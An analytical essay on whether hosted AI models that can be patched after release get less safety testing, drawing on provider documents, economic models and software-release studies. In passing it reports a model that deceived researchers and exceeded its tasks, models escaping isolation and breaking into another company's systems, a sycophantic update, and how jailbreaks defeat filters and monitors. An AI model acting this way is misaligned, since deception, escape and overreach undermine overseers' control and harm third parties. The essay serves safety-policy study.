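# Does the ability to patch hosted AI models after release lower the standard of safety testing before it?

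## What a provider can change after release, and what it cannot

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly operates other software, by running a user's input through billions of numerical parameters called weights. Developers set the weights in training, then release the model in one of two ways. A *hosted model* stays on servers its provider controls. People use it through an app such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies build it into their own products. An *open-weight model* is a set of files that anyone can download, run and modify.

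When someone finds a flaw in a model, a provider that hosts it can respond, but one that has published the weights may be unable to. OpenAI hosts most of its models but published the weights of two in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to get round their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, acknowledges in *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights, that users defeat the safeguards of hosted models too. But it says a host can respond, for instance by screening the data people send to the model.

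A provider that hosts its model can therefore correct flaws after release, so it has less reason to look for them beforehand. How serious this concern is depends on which parts of the hosted model the provider can correct, how fast, and with what side effects.

### The safety layers, and how a provider patches each one

A behavioural safeguard is anything meant to shape or limit what a model says or does. Hosted models have several, arranged so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. Each part that can be changed separately is called a safety layer. A patch is a change made to a safeguard or model after release to correct a flaw.

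Refusal training is the deepest layer because it changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then score the model's own answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds more likely. Patching this layer requires another round of this training. OpenAI tries out many small adjustments separately, merges them into one candidate and evaluates the result. It shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks, though that pace doesn't show how fast the company could retrain a model in an emergency.

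Retraining is also the patch most likely to disrupt a model's other behavior. Adjustments that each look good alone can combine badly. OpenAI suspects this happened in April 2025, when GPT-4o began flattering its users after an update. Retraining can still be worth the wait. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. Until then, it had been sending those conversations to a slower reasoning model, which required no new weights.

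The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of written instructions that the provider places before every conversation, and the provider can patch it by rewriting the text. This can take just hours. When OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it had new instructions running late that night. A rewrite affects everyone who uses the app, on every subject, so a careless sentence can do widespread damage. It also only steers the model, and OpenAI credited its Sunday rewrite with removing much, but not all, of the harm. A rewrite may also not reach business customers, who often use models through an API instead of the app. Anthropic periodically revises the instructions in its Claude apps, but according to its *System prompts*, those revisions do not apply to the API.

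Input and output filters are separate models, usually called classifiers, that read what the user sends and what the model answers and block certain exchanges. To build the filters for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, had a language model generate example conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. When someone finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, the provider can have a language model write many variations on it and train the classifier on those. Anthropic aims to reinforce its filters this way "within days to weeks", depending on the threat (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The method works best against attacks that resemble the one already seen.

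Filters don't change a model's weights, so patching a filter doesn't alter the answers it lets through. But filters use computing power and block some legitimate requests. An early prototype refused far too many. By February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had reported a version that raised refusal rates by 0.38%. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of live traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of the company's baseline filter. The two refusal figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend, but both are small. Filters are also limited in scope. At launch, the Opus 4 filters covered only biological weapons, a subject a classifier can learn to recognize. It is less clear what a filter against flattery would look for.

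Account monitoring targets users instead of text. Providers run slower, more accurate classifiers over stored conversations, pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and watch the forums and black markets where people trade jailbreaks. The patch is a ban or restriction on one account, which is quick to apply and affects only that customer, whether or not the decision is correct. Detection takes longer, and Anthropic acknowledges that its offline monitors cannot intervene during a conversation. Anthropic also exempts some customers from its filters after manually checking their organisation, compliance record and security, and it reserves the right to switch the filters back on.

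Finally, product limits determine who gets which features and how much of them. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists cybersecurity models in two access tiers, both reserved for approved defenders. Patching a limit usually means changing a setting, but a mistaken setting can stay in place for weeks. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings and accidentally shortened a third. It restored the third on February 4. Nobody has suggested that this hurt anyone, but it illustrates *exposure time*, the time from release until the provider has noticed a flaw and corrected it for all users. Resetting a value presumably takes minutes, so nearly all of those 25 days must have passed before OpenAI noticed the error or decided that it mattered.

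When no single layer offers a quick fix, a provider can roll back to an earlier version, which has the advantage of a track record. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours because the company moved traffic over carefully to keep the service stable. A rollback removes the good changes along with the bad, and it doesn't fix flaws that the earlier version shares, which likely include many jailbreaks.

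### Tests before release, and which of them can stop it

Pre-deployment testing is every check a company makes on a model and its safeguards before outside users get it. OpenAI listed its checks in May 2025. It ran the model on test questions in mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff chatted with it to see whether anything felt wrong. Safety evaluations checked its answers to dangerous or delicate requests. For the most advanced models, the company also tested whether they could cause severe harm, and had people inside and outside the company attack them, a practice called red-teaming. The last step was a trial with a small number of real users. OpenAI counts that trial as part of its review, but strictly it is the start of a staged rollout, since outside users already have the model.

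The standard of testing depends on which of these checks are *blocking evaluations*, meaning tests whose failure stops a release. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured how often models made things up or deceived people, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches. It had no launch test for flattery. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

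At least once since then, a model's behaviour does seem to have stopped its release. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI chose not to release the model even though it could have hosted it and patched it later. This shows that a provider that can patch won't necessarily release anything, but it is little evidence of how hard companies look for less obvious problems.

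Patches need testing too, and they are becoming more frequent. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It says it relies on a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up, and that experts check whether these measure the right things.

Most of the tests discussed so far concern behavioural safeguards. They measure how a model acts and how hard it is to make it act otherwise. In the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system never got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Tests of dangerous capability measure what the model could do for someone without any safeguards, and their results determine how strong the safeguards have to be. Under its *Preparedness Framework*,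 OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company judged that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High", which called for stronger safeguards.

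The ability to patch should affect tests for jailbreaks and tests for capabilities differently. A jailbreak found after launch becomes training data for the next filter, so a provider can reasonably plan to continue part of the search after release. Anthropic did this openly with Claude Opus 4 by making its pre-launch jailbreak bounty permanent. Missing a capability is a worse mistake, because updating a filter doesn't make the model itself less capable, and a provider that has underestimated a danger has probably built its safeguards and monitoring for a smaller one.

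Hosting can let a provider finish part of a capability assessment after release. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It switched on the stricter protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later. Whether that counts as less testing or as sensible caution depends on how good the protections were.

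### Where server-side control ends

Business customers don't want a model to change while they are using it, and providers promise them that it won't. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights and configuration behind each model name fixed and giving improved versions new names. A fix to refusal training therefore reaches these customers only when they switch to a new version. The company can still patch the systems around the model, mainly the filters.

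Old versions also stay available for a long time. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to retire them sooner. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for a GPT-4 version from June 2023, more than three years after its release. It set the same date for the original GPT-4o version from May 2024, although it had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A flaw can therefore be gone from the app but remain in other companies' products for months, and those months count toward exposure time, which runs until the fix reaches all users.

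A patch also can't undo harm that a model has already caused. By the time the provider fixes a flaw, someone may already have read the bad advice, saved the instructions or put the faulty code into a product. The harm can be greater when models act on other systems. OpenAI recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Providers also can't patch a stolen copy of a hosted model, which is why Anthropic pairs its filters with measures against theft of the weights.

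### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about patching bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

- **Claim A:** providers do less pre-deployment testing on models they can patch.
- **Claim B:** they launch those models with more flaws, known or unknown.
- **Claim C:** total harm is greater as a result.

Less testing before release doesn't leave more flaws in a model if the skipped tests would have found nothing. Even when it does leave more flaws, total harm can fall, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a provider that cannot patch tests its model for ten weeks and launches it with two flaws. Each flaw causes ten harmful incidents a day until a new model replaces the old one after 60 days, for a total of 2 × 10 × 60 = 1,200 incidents. If the provider can patch, suppose it tests for only two weeks and launches with five such flaws, but corrects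 each after six days. The total is then 5 × 10 × 6 = 300 incidents, three quarters fewer.

The result depends on how long the five flaws go uncorrected. At 24 days the totals would be equal, and beyond that C would be true. The result also depends on the incidents being comparable. One irreversible disaster on the first day would outweigh all the other incidents, however quickly the provider patched the flaw.

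If the provider had tested for the full ten weeks and also patched within six days, the total would have been 2 × 10 × 6 = 120 incidents. Compared with that, the shorter testing caused 180 extra incidents but made the model available eight weeks sooner. Claim C is about whether the ability to patch leaves people worse off overall, but someone deciding whether to require more testing of a model that its provider can already patch should weigh those 180 incidents against the value of having the model eight weeks earlier.

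## Why cheap patching makes earlier release pay

A company that delays a launch to keep testing loses revenue, user feedback and perhaps its lead over rivals, but if it launches early, it has more flaws to deal with afterwards. Economists have modelled this choice for ordinary software since around 1980. In their models that allow for patches, a company that can repair its product cheaply after launch usually does best to launch sooner and with more bugs. This result fits claims A and B. Claim C, that total harm is greater as a result, holds only under further conditions, which we can find with simple arithmetic.

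### A patch costs the same however many copies it repairs

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it later. The argument starts from the fact that a patch costs about the same to develop whether the program has a thousand users or a hundred million, because engineers have to find the cause of the bug, write a fix and check it in either case. Sending the fix to one more user costs almost nothing. A patch that costs $1 million to develop therefore works out at $100 per copy for a program with 10,000 users, and ten cents per copy for one with 10 million. A carmaker that has fitted faulty brakes doesn't get this saving, because a mechanic has to work on every car.

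Market size therefore affects the release date. With more customers, the company gains more from each day of earlier sales, and each bug does more damage, but a patch costs no more to write. The company can therefore afford to fix more bugs after launch, and a bug it will soon fix is a weaker reason to delay the release. Arora and colleagues conclude that a larger market gives a vendor an incentive to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch afterwards. For physical goods, they find that market size has no effect on quality. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) also found that investment in patching and early release reinforce each other, so a company that spends more on its ability to patch can enter the market sooner.

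The largest AI providers have enormous markets, so the argument should apply strongly to them. It applies less well to patches with side effects. A new filter that blocks some legitimate requests makes the product slightly worse for every user who sends one, and the total loss grows with the number of users.

### Hosting brings the release date forward again

Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, compared a traditional vendor, whose customers run its software on their own machines, with one that hosts it for them. In their model, the host makes the most profit by releasing earlier than the traditional vendor, with more defects, and then fixing a smaller proportion of them. This is true even though the host bears a larger share of the cost when something goes wrong. It also earns more than the traditional vendor, despite its higher defect costs.

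The most likely explanation for the earlier release is that a host can repair its product faster. It only has to change its own servers, while customers who run their own software have to install each patch, and many put it off. A new patch can even increase the danger for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find what the vendor fixed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, includes this tactic, and attackers in the model stop using it once patches spread fast enough. A defect may cost a host more per day than it would cost a traditional vendor, but less in total, because it lasts for fewer days.

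Speed doesn't explain why the host would fix a smaller proportion of its defects. Perhaps each fix costs more than the last, as engineers move from obvious bugs to obscure ones. A vendor that launches with 10 bugs might then fix 6 of them, while a host that launches with 20 fixes 9. The host has fixed more bugs but has 11 left, compared with the vendor's 4. In Choudhary and Zhang's model, too, the host's product has more defects than the traditional vendor's even after patching.

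This matters for AI because a flaw that the provider never fixes has a very long exposure time. If a provider fixes nine flaws out of ten after 20 days and leaves the tenth unfixed for 500, the average exposure time is 68 days.

### A worked example

A small mathematical model shows how the ability to patch affects both testing and harm. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

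Suppose an AI model has *N* flaws when testing begins, and testers find and fix a constant proportion *k* of the remaining flaws each day. After *t* days, *N*·e^(−*kt*) flaws are left. Testing has diminishing returns, since 5% of 20 flaws is a whole flaw but 5% of two flaws is a tenth of one. Each flaw that remains at launch does harm worth *h* per day for the exposure time *E*. Each day of delay costs the company *c*. For now, assume that the company also pays for all the harm. Its total cost is then:

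*c*·*t* + *N*·e^(−*kt*)·*h*·*E*

The company should keep testing for as long as another day prevents more harm than the delay costs. One more day removes a proportion *k* of the remaining harm, so the company should stop when *k* times that harm equals *c*. This gives a best testing time of:

*t* = ln(*k*·*N*·*h*·*E*/*c*)/*k*

If the result is negative, the company should launch at once.

Now suppose there are 20 flaws, testers find 5% of the remaining flaws per day (*k* = 0.05), each flaw does $0.1 million of harm per day, and each day of delay costs $1 million. The table compares three exposure times. The first, 500 days, represents a model that nobody can patch, so each flaw lasts until people stop using the model.

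| Exposure time | Days of testing | Flaws at launch | Harm | Cost of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 days | 78 | 0.4 | $20m | $78m | $98m |
| 20 days | 14 | 10 | $20m | $14m | $34m |
| 5 days | 0 | 20 | $10m | $0 | $10m |

When the exposure time falls from 500 days to 20, the company cuts its testing by 64 days and launches with 25 times as many flaws. Each flaw does a twenty-fifth as much harm, so the total stays at *c*/*k*, or $20 million, which doesn't depend on the exposure time. The company has used the whole benefit of faster patching to launch sooner. Claims A and B are true here, and claim C is false.

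If the company can correct flaws within five days, no testing is worthwhile. The first day of testing would cost $1 million and prevent about 5% of $10 million in harm, or $0.5 million. With these numbers, testing stops being worthwhile once the exposure time falls to ten days. Below that, faster patching does reduce harm, because the company has no testing left to cut.

If the company patched within 20 days and also tested for the full 78, harm would fall from $20 million to $0.8 million, but the extra delay would cost $64 million. On these figures the extra testing isn't worth it, though that could change if people outside the company bore some of the harm.

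Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, built a more detailed model on the same lines. Bugs again decline exponentially during testing, a late release loses the company business, and patches are so cheap that Roy and Bagchi ignore their cost. In their model, testers can also continue after launch, while users find bugs too. To minimise its costs, the company keeps testing after release until another day of testing would cost more than the bugs it would catch. The number of bugs left at that point is always the same.

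### Looking for flaws after launch

Continued testing can make an early release safer than a late one. In *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012) compared two policies for custom-built business software, stopping testing on the day of release and continuing it for a while afterward. A developer that continues testing releases earlier and with more undetected bugs, but the expected number of failures in use and the total cost are both lower. This is strong theoretical support for treating claims B and C separately, but it applies only to a developer that keeps testing after release, not to one that launches early and waits for complaints.

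Users also find flaws. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, modelled a vendor whose customers report errors, so that it detects bugs faster as more people adopt the product. The vendor also loses goodwill in proportion to the number of users and the number of bugs remaining. An early bug therefore does the vendor little harm if the product starts with few users, since the vendor may have fixed it before most people arrive. When OpenAI releases a new model to everyone on ChatGPT, it detects flaws quickly, but they affect a huge number of users on the first day. A staged rollout restores some of the advantage of starting small. More error reporting usually favours earlier release, but August and Niculescu also found cases in which it makes later release better.

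A company can also pay outsiders to look for flaws, as Anthropic does with its permanent jailbreak bounty. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race between ethical hackers, who report security flaws to the vendor, and criminals, who exploit them. A bounty makes the ethical hackers search harder, so they find more of the severe flaws first, and the vendor pays rewards for those flaws instead of suffering breaches. Because flaws that survive testing now cost the vendor less, further testing is worth less, and in the paper's basic model the vendor releases earlier.

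Gal-Or and colleagues caution that slow patching can cancel the reason for releasing early, because a flaw remains dangerous between the report and the fix. Poor or duplicate reports can also overwhelm the people who check them. AI speeds up the writing of patches but also makes it easier to produce such reports. They recommend bounties in addition to internal testing, not as a replacement. Their model maximises the vendor's profit and leaves out what users lose while a flaw is still secret, so it can show that an early release is profitable but not that it is safe.

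### How patching can increase harm

In the worked example, harm stays at $20 million because the company knows how long its flaws will last. Suppose it expects to fix them in 20 days but takes 60. It tests for 14 days and launches with ten flaws, which cause $60 million of harm. With an accurate forecast, it would have tested for 36 days and kept the harm to $20 million.

The model assumes that the number of flaws doesn't affect how long each one takes to fix. That assumption is most likely to fail after an early release, when there are many flaws to fix. For example, a company might know from experience that it can fix a flaw in 20 days but forget that it can work on only two at once. If it had ten flaws, it would fix the first two by day 20 and the last two by day 100, and the average exposure time would be 60 days instead of 20.

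A company that expects to patch flaws in 20 days but takes 60 raises its total cost by about $18 million. If it expects to take 60 days but takes only 20, it tests for longer than it needs to, which raises its total cost by about $9 million. A company that is unsure how quickly it can patch should therefore lean towards more testing. It should also plan around the average time that flaws stay exposed, counting those it notices late or never fixes, since these can account for most of the harm.

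The company also has to plan for harm that no patch can undo. Suppose each flaw causes a one-off harm of $2 million on top of its daily harm. If the company can patch within 20 days and ignores the one-off harm when planning, it still tests for 14 days and launches with ten flaws. Each flaw now causes $4 million of harm, or $40 million in total.

A company that can't patch could ignore the same harm with little consequence. It already tests for 78 days to limit the daily harm from lasting flaws, and that testing also protects people against sudden ones. It therefore launches with only 0.4 flaws, and the total rises from $20 million to $20.8 million. Claim C is true in this case because the ability to patch has led to almost twice as much harm.

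If the company that can patch counts the one-off harm, it tests for 28 days, launches with five flaws and brings the harm back to $20 million. Even if it could fix every flaw immediately after the one-off harm occurred, it should still test for 14 days. For the worst misuse of AI, such as help with a biological weapon, the one-off harm matters more than the speed of the patch.

### When other people pay for the harm

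In the example so far, the company pays for all the harm its product causes. If it pays for only half, it tests for 14 fewer days whether or not it can patch. Testing falls from 78 days to 64 without patches, and from 14 days to none with patches and a 20-day exposure time. Harm doubles to $40 million in both cases.

Harm to others is therefore a reason to worry about early release in general, but it doesn't by itself make patching more dangerous. If the company pays for only a quarter of the harm, patching reduces the total. The company that can't patch now causes $80 million of harm, while the one that can still causes $40 million, because it was already doing no testing before launch and had none left to cut.

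The same arithmetic can reproduce part of Choudhary and Zhang's result. Suppose a traditional vendor pays for a quarter of the harm, and flaws last 200 days because customers are slow to install patches. Each flaw costs the vendor $5 million, so it tests for 32 days and launches with four flaws. A host that pays for all the harm but corrects flaws within 20 days loses only $2 million per flaw, so it tests for 14 days and launches with ten. But those ten flaws cause $20 million of harm in total, compared with $80 million from the vendor's four.

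Arora and colleagues found that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This appears to be because a monopolist charges more and sells to fewer people than would be ideal, so it has fewer copies over which to spread the cost of a patch. Society would gain from a wider and earlier release with more repairs afterwards. Choudhary and Zhang similarly found that a hosted product may have fewer defects left after patching than is socially efficient. If this were true of AI, a rule requiring more testing could make people worse off.

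Both results come from weighing a vendor's interests against its customers', and they may not hold when a product harms people who never used it. A company may launch too late because it neglects the benefit to users of having the product sooner, or too early because it neglects the harm to others.

Suppose, in the worked example, that each day of delay costs society $2 million, of which the company loses $1 million and its users the rest, and that flaws last 60 days. The best testing time for society is 22 days. If the company pays for all the harm, it tests for 36 days, which is too long, as in the 2006 result. If it pays for half, it tests for the ideal 22 days, and if it pays for a quarter, it tests for only eight. In general, the company launches too early when the share of the harm it pays for is smaller than its share of the benefit from launching sooner.

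Whether an AI provider loses when its model causes harm probably depends on the flaw. A model that flatters people or gives poor answers mostly affects its own users, who can complain or leave, so the provider loses too. A cyberattack or a biological weapon may harm people who have no connection with the provider. Unless liability law makes the provider pay for that harm, the 2006 result is a poor argument against requiring more testing for such dangers.

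Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, considered a program's security separately from what it can do, and found that a monopolist provides less security than a planner acting for society would. Secure software is expensive to develop, and customers often don't value it enough to pay for it. But Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2011), in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, found that releasing patches can improve security and benefit society if they are cheap for customers to apply or for the vendor to develop. Hosted apps meet the first condition almost automatically, because users have nothing to install.

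AI providers also face competition. In the 2003 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues added a second company to the market. The company with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spends more on patching. In the worked example, a rival makes delay more expensive because customers may go elsewhere. If the cost of delay doubles to $2 million a day, a company that can patch within 20 days stops testing before launch, and the harm doubles to $40 million. Society may gain little from the earlier launch, because customers the company would have lost to a rival would still have had a product to use.

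### How much depends on the assumptions

August and Niculescu trace the standard assumption of a constant rate of discovery to a 1979 model and note that many later studies use it. The assumption implies that testers would eventually find nearly every error. But according to *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software*, testing typically uncovers only a small fraction of errors. Each remaining error is unlikely to cause trouble, but together they can cause frequent failures after release.

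Models that the provider can patch have an advantage when a flaw is one that no amount of testing would reveal. Suppose there are five more flaws of this sort. They would cause $250 million of harm over 500 days, but only $10 million over 20 days. Jailbreaks may be such flaws, because attackers can keep inventing new ones that weren't in anyone's tests.

The example also assumes that patches don't introduce new flaws. Roy and Bagchi start from the same assumption, though they allow for relaxing it. The assumption is doubtful for AI models, whose behaviour can change unexpectedly after retraining. If one patch in four introduced another flaw of the same kind, and the patches for those flaws sometimes introduced more, the harm from a 20-day exposure time would rise from $20 million to about $27 million. A company that expected this could make up for it by testing for about six more days.

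Flaws also differ in how much harm they do and how long they last. Using averages for both works well enough if the two are unrelated, but it understates the harm if the most harmful flaws are also the hardest to notice. That might happen when someone who has found a useful jailbreak keeps quiet.

Claim C may depend most on the assumption that every day of delay costs the same. *The Oracle's Gambit* treats the cost of delay as one of the main influences on how long a lab holds a model back. Higher costs shorten the wait, while a larger jump in capability lengthens it. In the worked example, the company stops testing when the remaining harm equals the cost of one more day divided by *k*. A company that can't patch reaches that point on day 78, and one that can patch reaches it on day 14. The remaining harm is the same in both cases only if a day of delay costs as much on day 14 as on day 78.

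Roy and Bagchi, like Gal-Or and colleagues, assume that delay becomes more expensive over time. In that case, the company that can't patch faces the higher daily cost of delay and leaves more harm, so patching makes people safer. But in a race to launch first, delay may cost most in the early days. Suppose that delay costs $2 million a day for the first 30 days and $1 million a day after that. A company that can't patch still tests for 78 days and causes $20 million of harm. A company that can patch within 20 days launches immediately and causes $40 million of harm, even though it forecasts everything correctly and pays for all the harm it causes.

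## What continuous deployment did to testing in ordinary software

Software companies have been able to patch cheaply for a long time, so their history is a test of the economists' prediction that cheap repair leads to earlier release with more bugs. Many now practise continuous deployment, which means sending each change to users as soon as it passes a series of automated checks, instead of saving changes for one large release. By 2015, Amazon was deploying changes too fast for anyone to test them by hand. Gene Kim puts its pace that year at 136,000 deployments a day in his foreword to *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey by DORA, a research group at Google.

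Companies that release software quickly have narrowed some of their pre-release testing and added checks during and after release that can stop or reverse a change. Whether this approach works for AI models depends on whether such checks can detect the models' failures.

### How a change reaches users

Suppose an engineer at an online shop rewrites part of the payment page. Before the change can go any further, it has to pass automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code on fixed inputs and check that the results are correct. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, runs thousands of these tests whenever a developer submits a change.

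The next step is a staged rollout. The company releases the change to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and widens the release only if measurements such as error rates stay acceptable. Engineers often call this first release a canary. If the new page rejects every card for an hour, the failure affects 1% of customers instead of all of them.

Firefox's stages are much slower. When Mozilla adopted them in 2011, a new feature spent six weeks with about 100,000 developers and contributors, six with about a million outside testers and six with about 10 million beta users before it reached the public. Mozilla published a new version every six weeks, but each one had spent at least 18 weeks in these stages.

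An A/B comparison also gives the change to only some users, but it is meant to show whether the change is an improvement. The company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the groups on a chosen measure, such as the share who complete a purchase. With 100,000 users in each group, a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% is about three times the difference that chance typically produces. With 1,000 in each, the same rise could not be distinguished from chance.

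A feature switch is a setting that turns one part of a program on or off without a new release. Engineers can use it to hide unfinished work or to withdraw a faulty feature without changing the rest of the program. For wider problems, they can use automatic rollback, in which monitoring software restores the previous version when, for example, the number of failed payments passes a set threshold.

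An error budget limits the pace of releases. The team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept, and once failures reach that amount, it stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, its budget is 0.1% of the month, or about 43 minutes. A team that breaks the service for half an hour with a hasty release has about 13 minutes left for the rest of the month.

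A company that does all this can drop the long test phase before a big release. It still has to write the tests, wait at each stage, watch the measurements, and stop releasing after enough failures.

### Testing at Firefox and ING

Research on rapid release is closely related to the question of patching but doesn't quite answer it. Mozilla could patch Firefox both before and after 2011, but that year it sped up its release schedule from roughly one major version a year to one every six weeks, largely because Google's Chrome was taking its users.

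*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* by Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues analysed 312,502 test runs from June 2006 to June 2012, covering five major versions on the old schedule and nine on the new one. The runs used 1,547 test cases, about 90% of them manual. In one test case, the tester had to visit two websites, click Back twice and Forward twice, and check that the right pages appeared.

Under the new schedule, testers did a median of 127 runs per day, up from 51. But the number of different cases they ran fell from almost 1,100 on version 4 to 270 on version 5 and about 100 on version 12. A Mozilla quality engineer told the researchers that the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on areas prone to failure. The team kept a fixed set of tests for parts that often broke, such as the Flash plug-in, and a changing set for recent breakages and risky new features. The engineer considered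 the narrow scope a strength, because the team could examine a few areas in depth.

Mozilla also lost most of its testers. The system recorded 6,010 people testing the older versions and 105 testing the newer ones, and the typical number of runs per tester per day more than tripled. Mozilla brought in more contractors to keep up. A small team that keeps checking known trouble spots should be good at catching old faults that return, but it is probably worse than thousands of volunteers with different computers and habits at finding faults nobody expected.

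The narrower testing fits claim A, that providers do less pre-deployment testing on models they can patch, though the figures leave out most of Mozilla's automated tests. Firefox 10 may also support the claim, because testers did far more test runs on it than on the other rapid versions, and Mozilla had designed it for organisations that wanted to keep one version for 54 weeks. But testers did some of those extra runs later, before updates to Firefox 10, so it isn't clear how much of the extra testing Mozilla did because the version had to last.

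Khomh and colleagues studied crash reports and the bug reports linked to them for versions released in 2010 and 2011. They found no significant difference between the two schedules in bugs reported per day after release, or in crashes per day. On the new schedule, developers fixed bugs faster, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but the browser crashed sooner, after a median of 360 seconds of use instead of 660. Developers also fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported after release. They fixed at least half for almost every version on the old schedule, but for no version on the new one.

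The earlier crashes may have little to do with the schedule, since a Mozilla engineer pointed to several large projects that began around the same time. The other two results are probably related. An engineer explained that developers fix easy bugs at once and postpone hard ones to later versions, so the six-day median covers only the bugs that developers fixed and understates exposure time. The pattern also resembles Choudhary and Zhang's economic model, in which a company that hosts its software releases it earlier and then fixes a smaller proportion of the defects.

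Khomh and colleagues found no extra bugs, which fits poorly with claim B, that companies launch with more flaws. But they counted only bugs linked to crashes, which a program can report automatically, so their result doesn't show whether less noticeable faults increased.

*Releasing Fast and Slow* (Kula, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019) compared software teams at the Dutch bank ING. Of the bank's 611 teams, 433 released at least every three weeks and 178 released less often. The researchers surveyed 461 employees and examined two years of code measurements from 190 teams. Automated tests exercised a median of 68% of the branches, or alternative paths through the code, in the fast releases and 49% in the slow ones. The fast releases also broke fewer coding rules.

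This appears to contradict claim A, but the slow teams may have been slow because of the kind of software they maintained, in which case releasing faster wouldn't have raised their coverage. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether they check for the right things. Developers on the fast teams described a shift in testing like Mozilla's, towards new and high-risk features and away from checking that old features still work. Kula and colleagues had no data on how users rated the software.

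Staff at the two companies disagreed about whether frequent releases added pressure. A Mozilla engineer said they left less reason to cram in unfinished features, because a feature that misses one version waits only six weeks for the next. The short wait makes delay less harmful, which in the economic models favours more testing. But many ING developers felt more deadline pressure with short cycles, and a few admitted to making worse choices in a hurry.

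Evidence beyond these two cases is thin. In a longer version of the Firefox paper, under the same title, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues reviewed roughly 50 papers and found little empirical support for the supposed advantages and disadvantages of rapid release.

### Speed and stability when AI writes the code

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in the summer of 2025. It measured how fast teams delivered changes and how unstable the results were, based on how many deployments needed immediate repair or were unplanned responses to an incident. Nearly 40% of respondents fell into groups that were both fast and stable, and DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. The survey shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a slow team could speed up without breaking more.

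Respondents who relied more on AI reported faster delivery but also more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes such instability to weak controls, because a larger volume of changes causes trouble where automated testing is poor and feedback is slow. DORA found no evidence that instability did less damage where people used AI heavily, as it should if fast repair made failures harmless. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout. This was a test of one version of the argument that instability is acceptable because a team that ships quickly can also repair quickly, which is close to the argument against claim C (that total harm is greater). The data don't support that argument, though they are people's own ratings at a single point in time and so can't establish cause.

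CircleCI runs automated tests for software teams. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that the median team's activity was up 15% on feature branches, where developers work on changes separately, but down 7% on the main branch, the shared code that goes to users. Main-branch runs succeeded 70.8% of the time in the first quarter of 2026 and 76.7% in the second, compared with the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024 (CircleCI, 2026). By August the success rate had recovered from its low and teams were running more checks on each change, but most teams still weren't shipping faster, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026).

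Users do not see a failed run, and in many cases it means that a test blocked faulty code. The CircleCI figures therefore suggest that automated tests do limit speed, since AI let developers write code faster than their teams could check and merge it.

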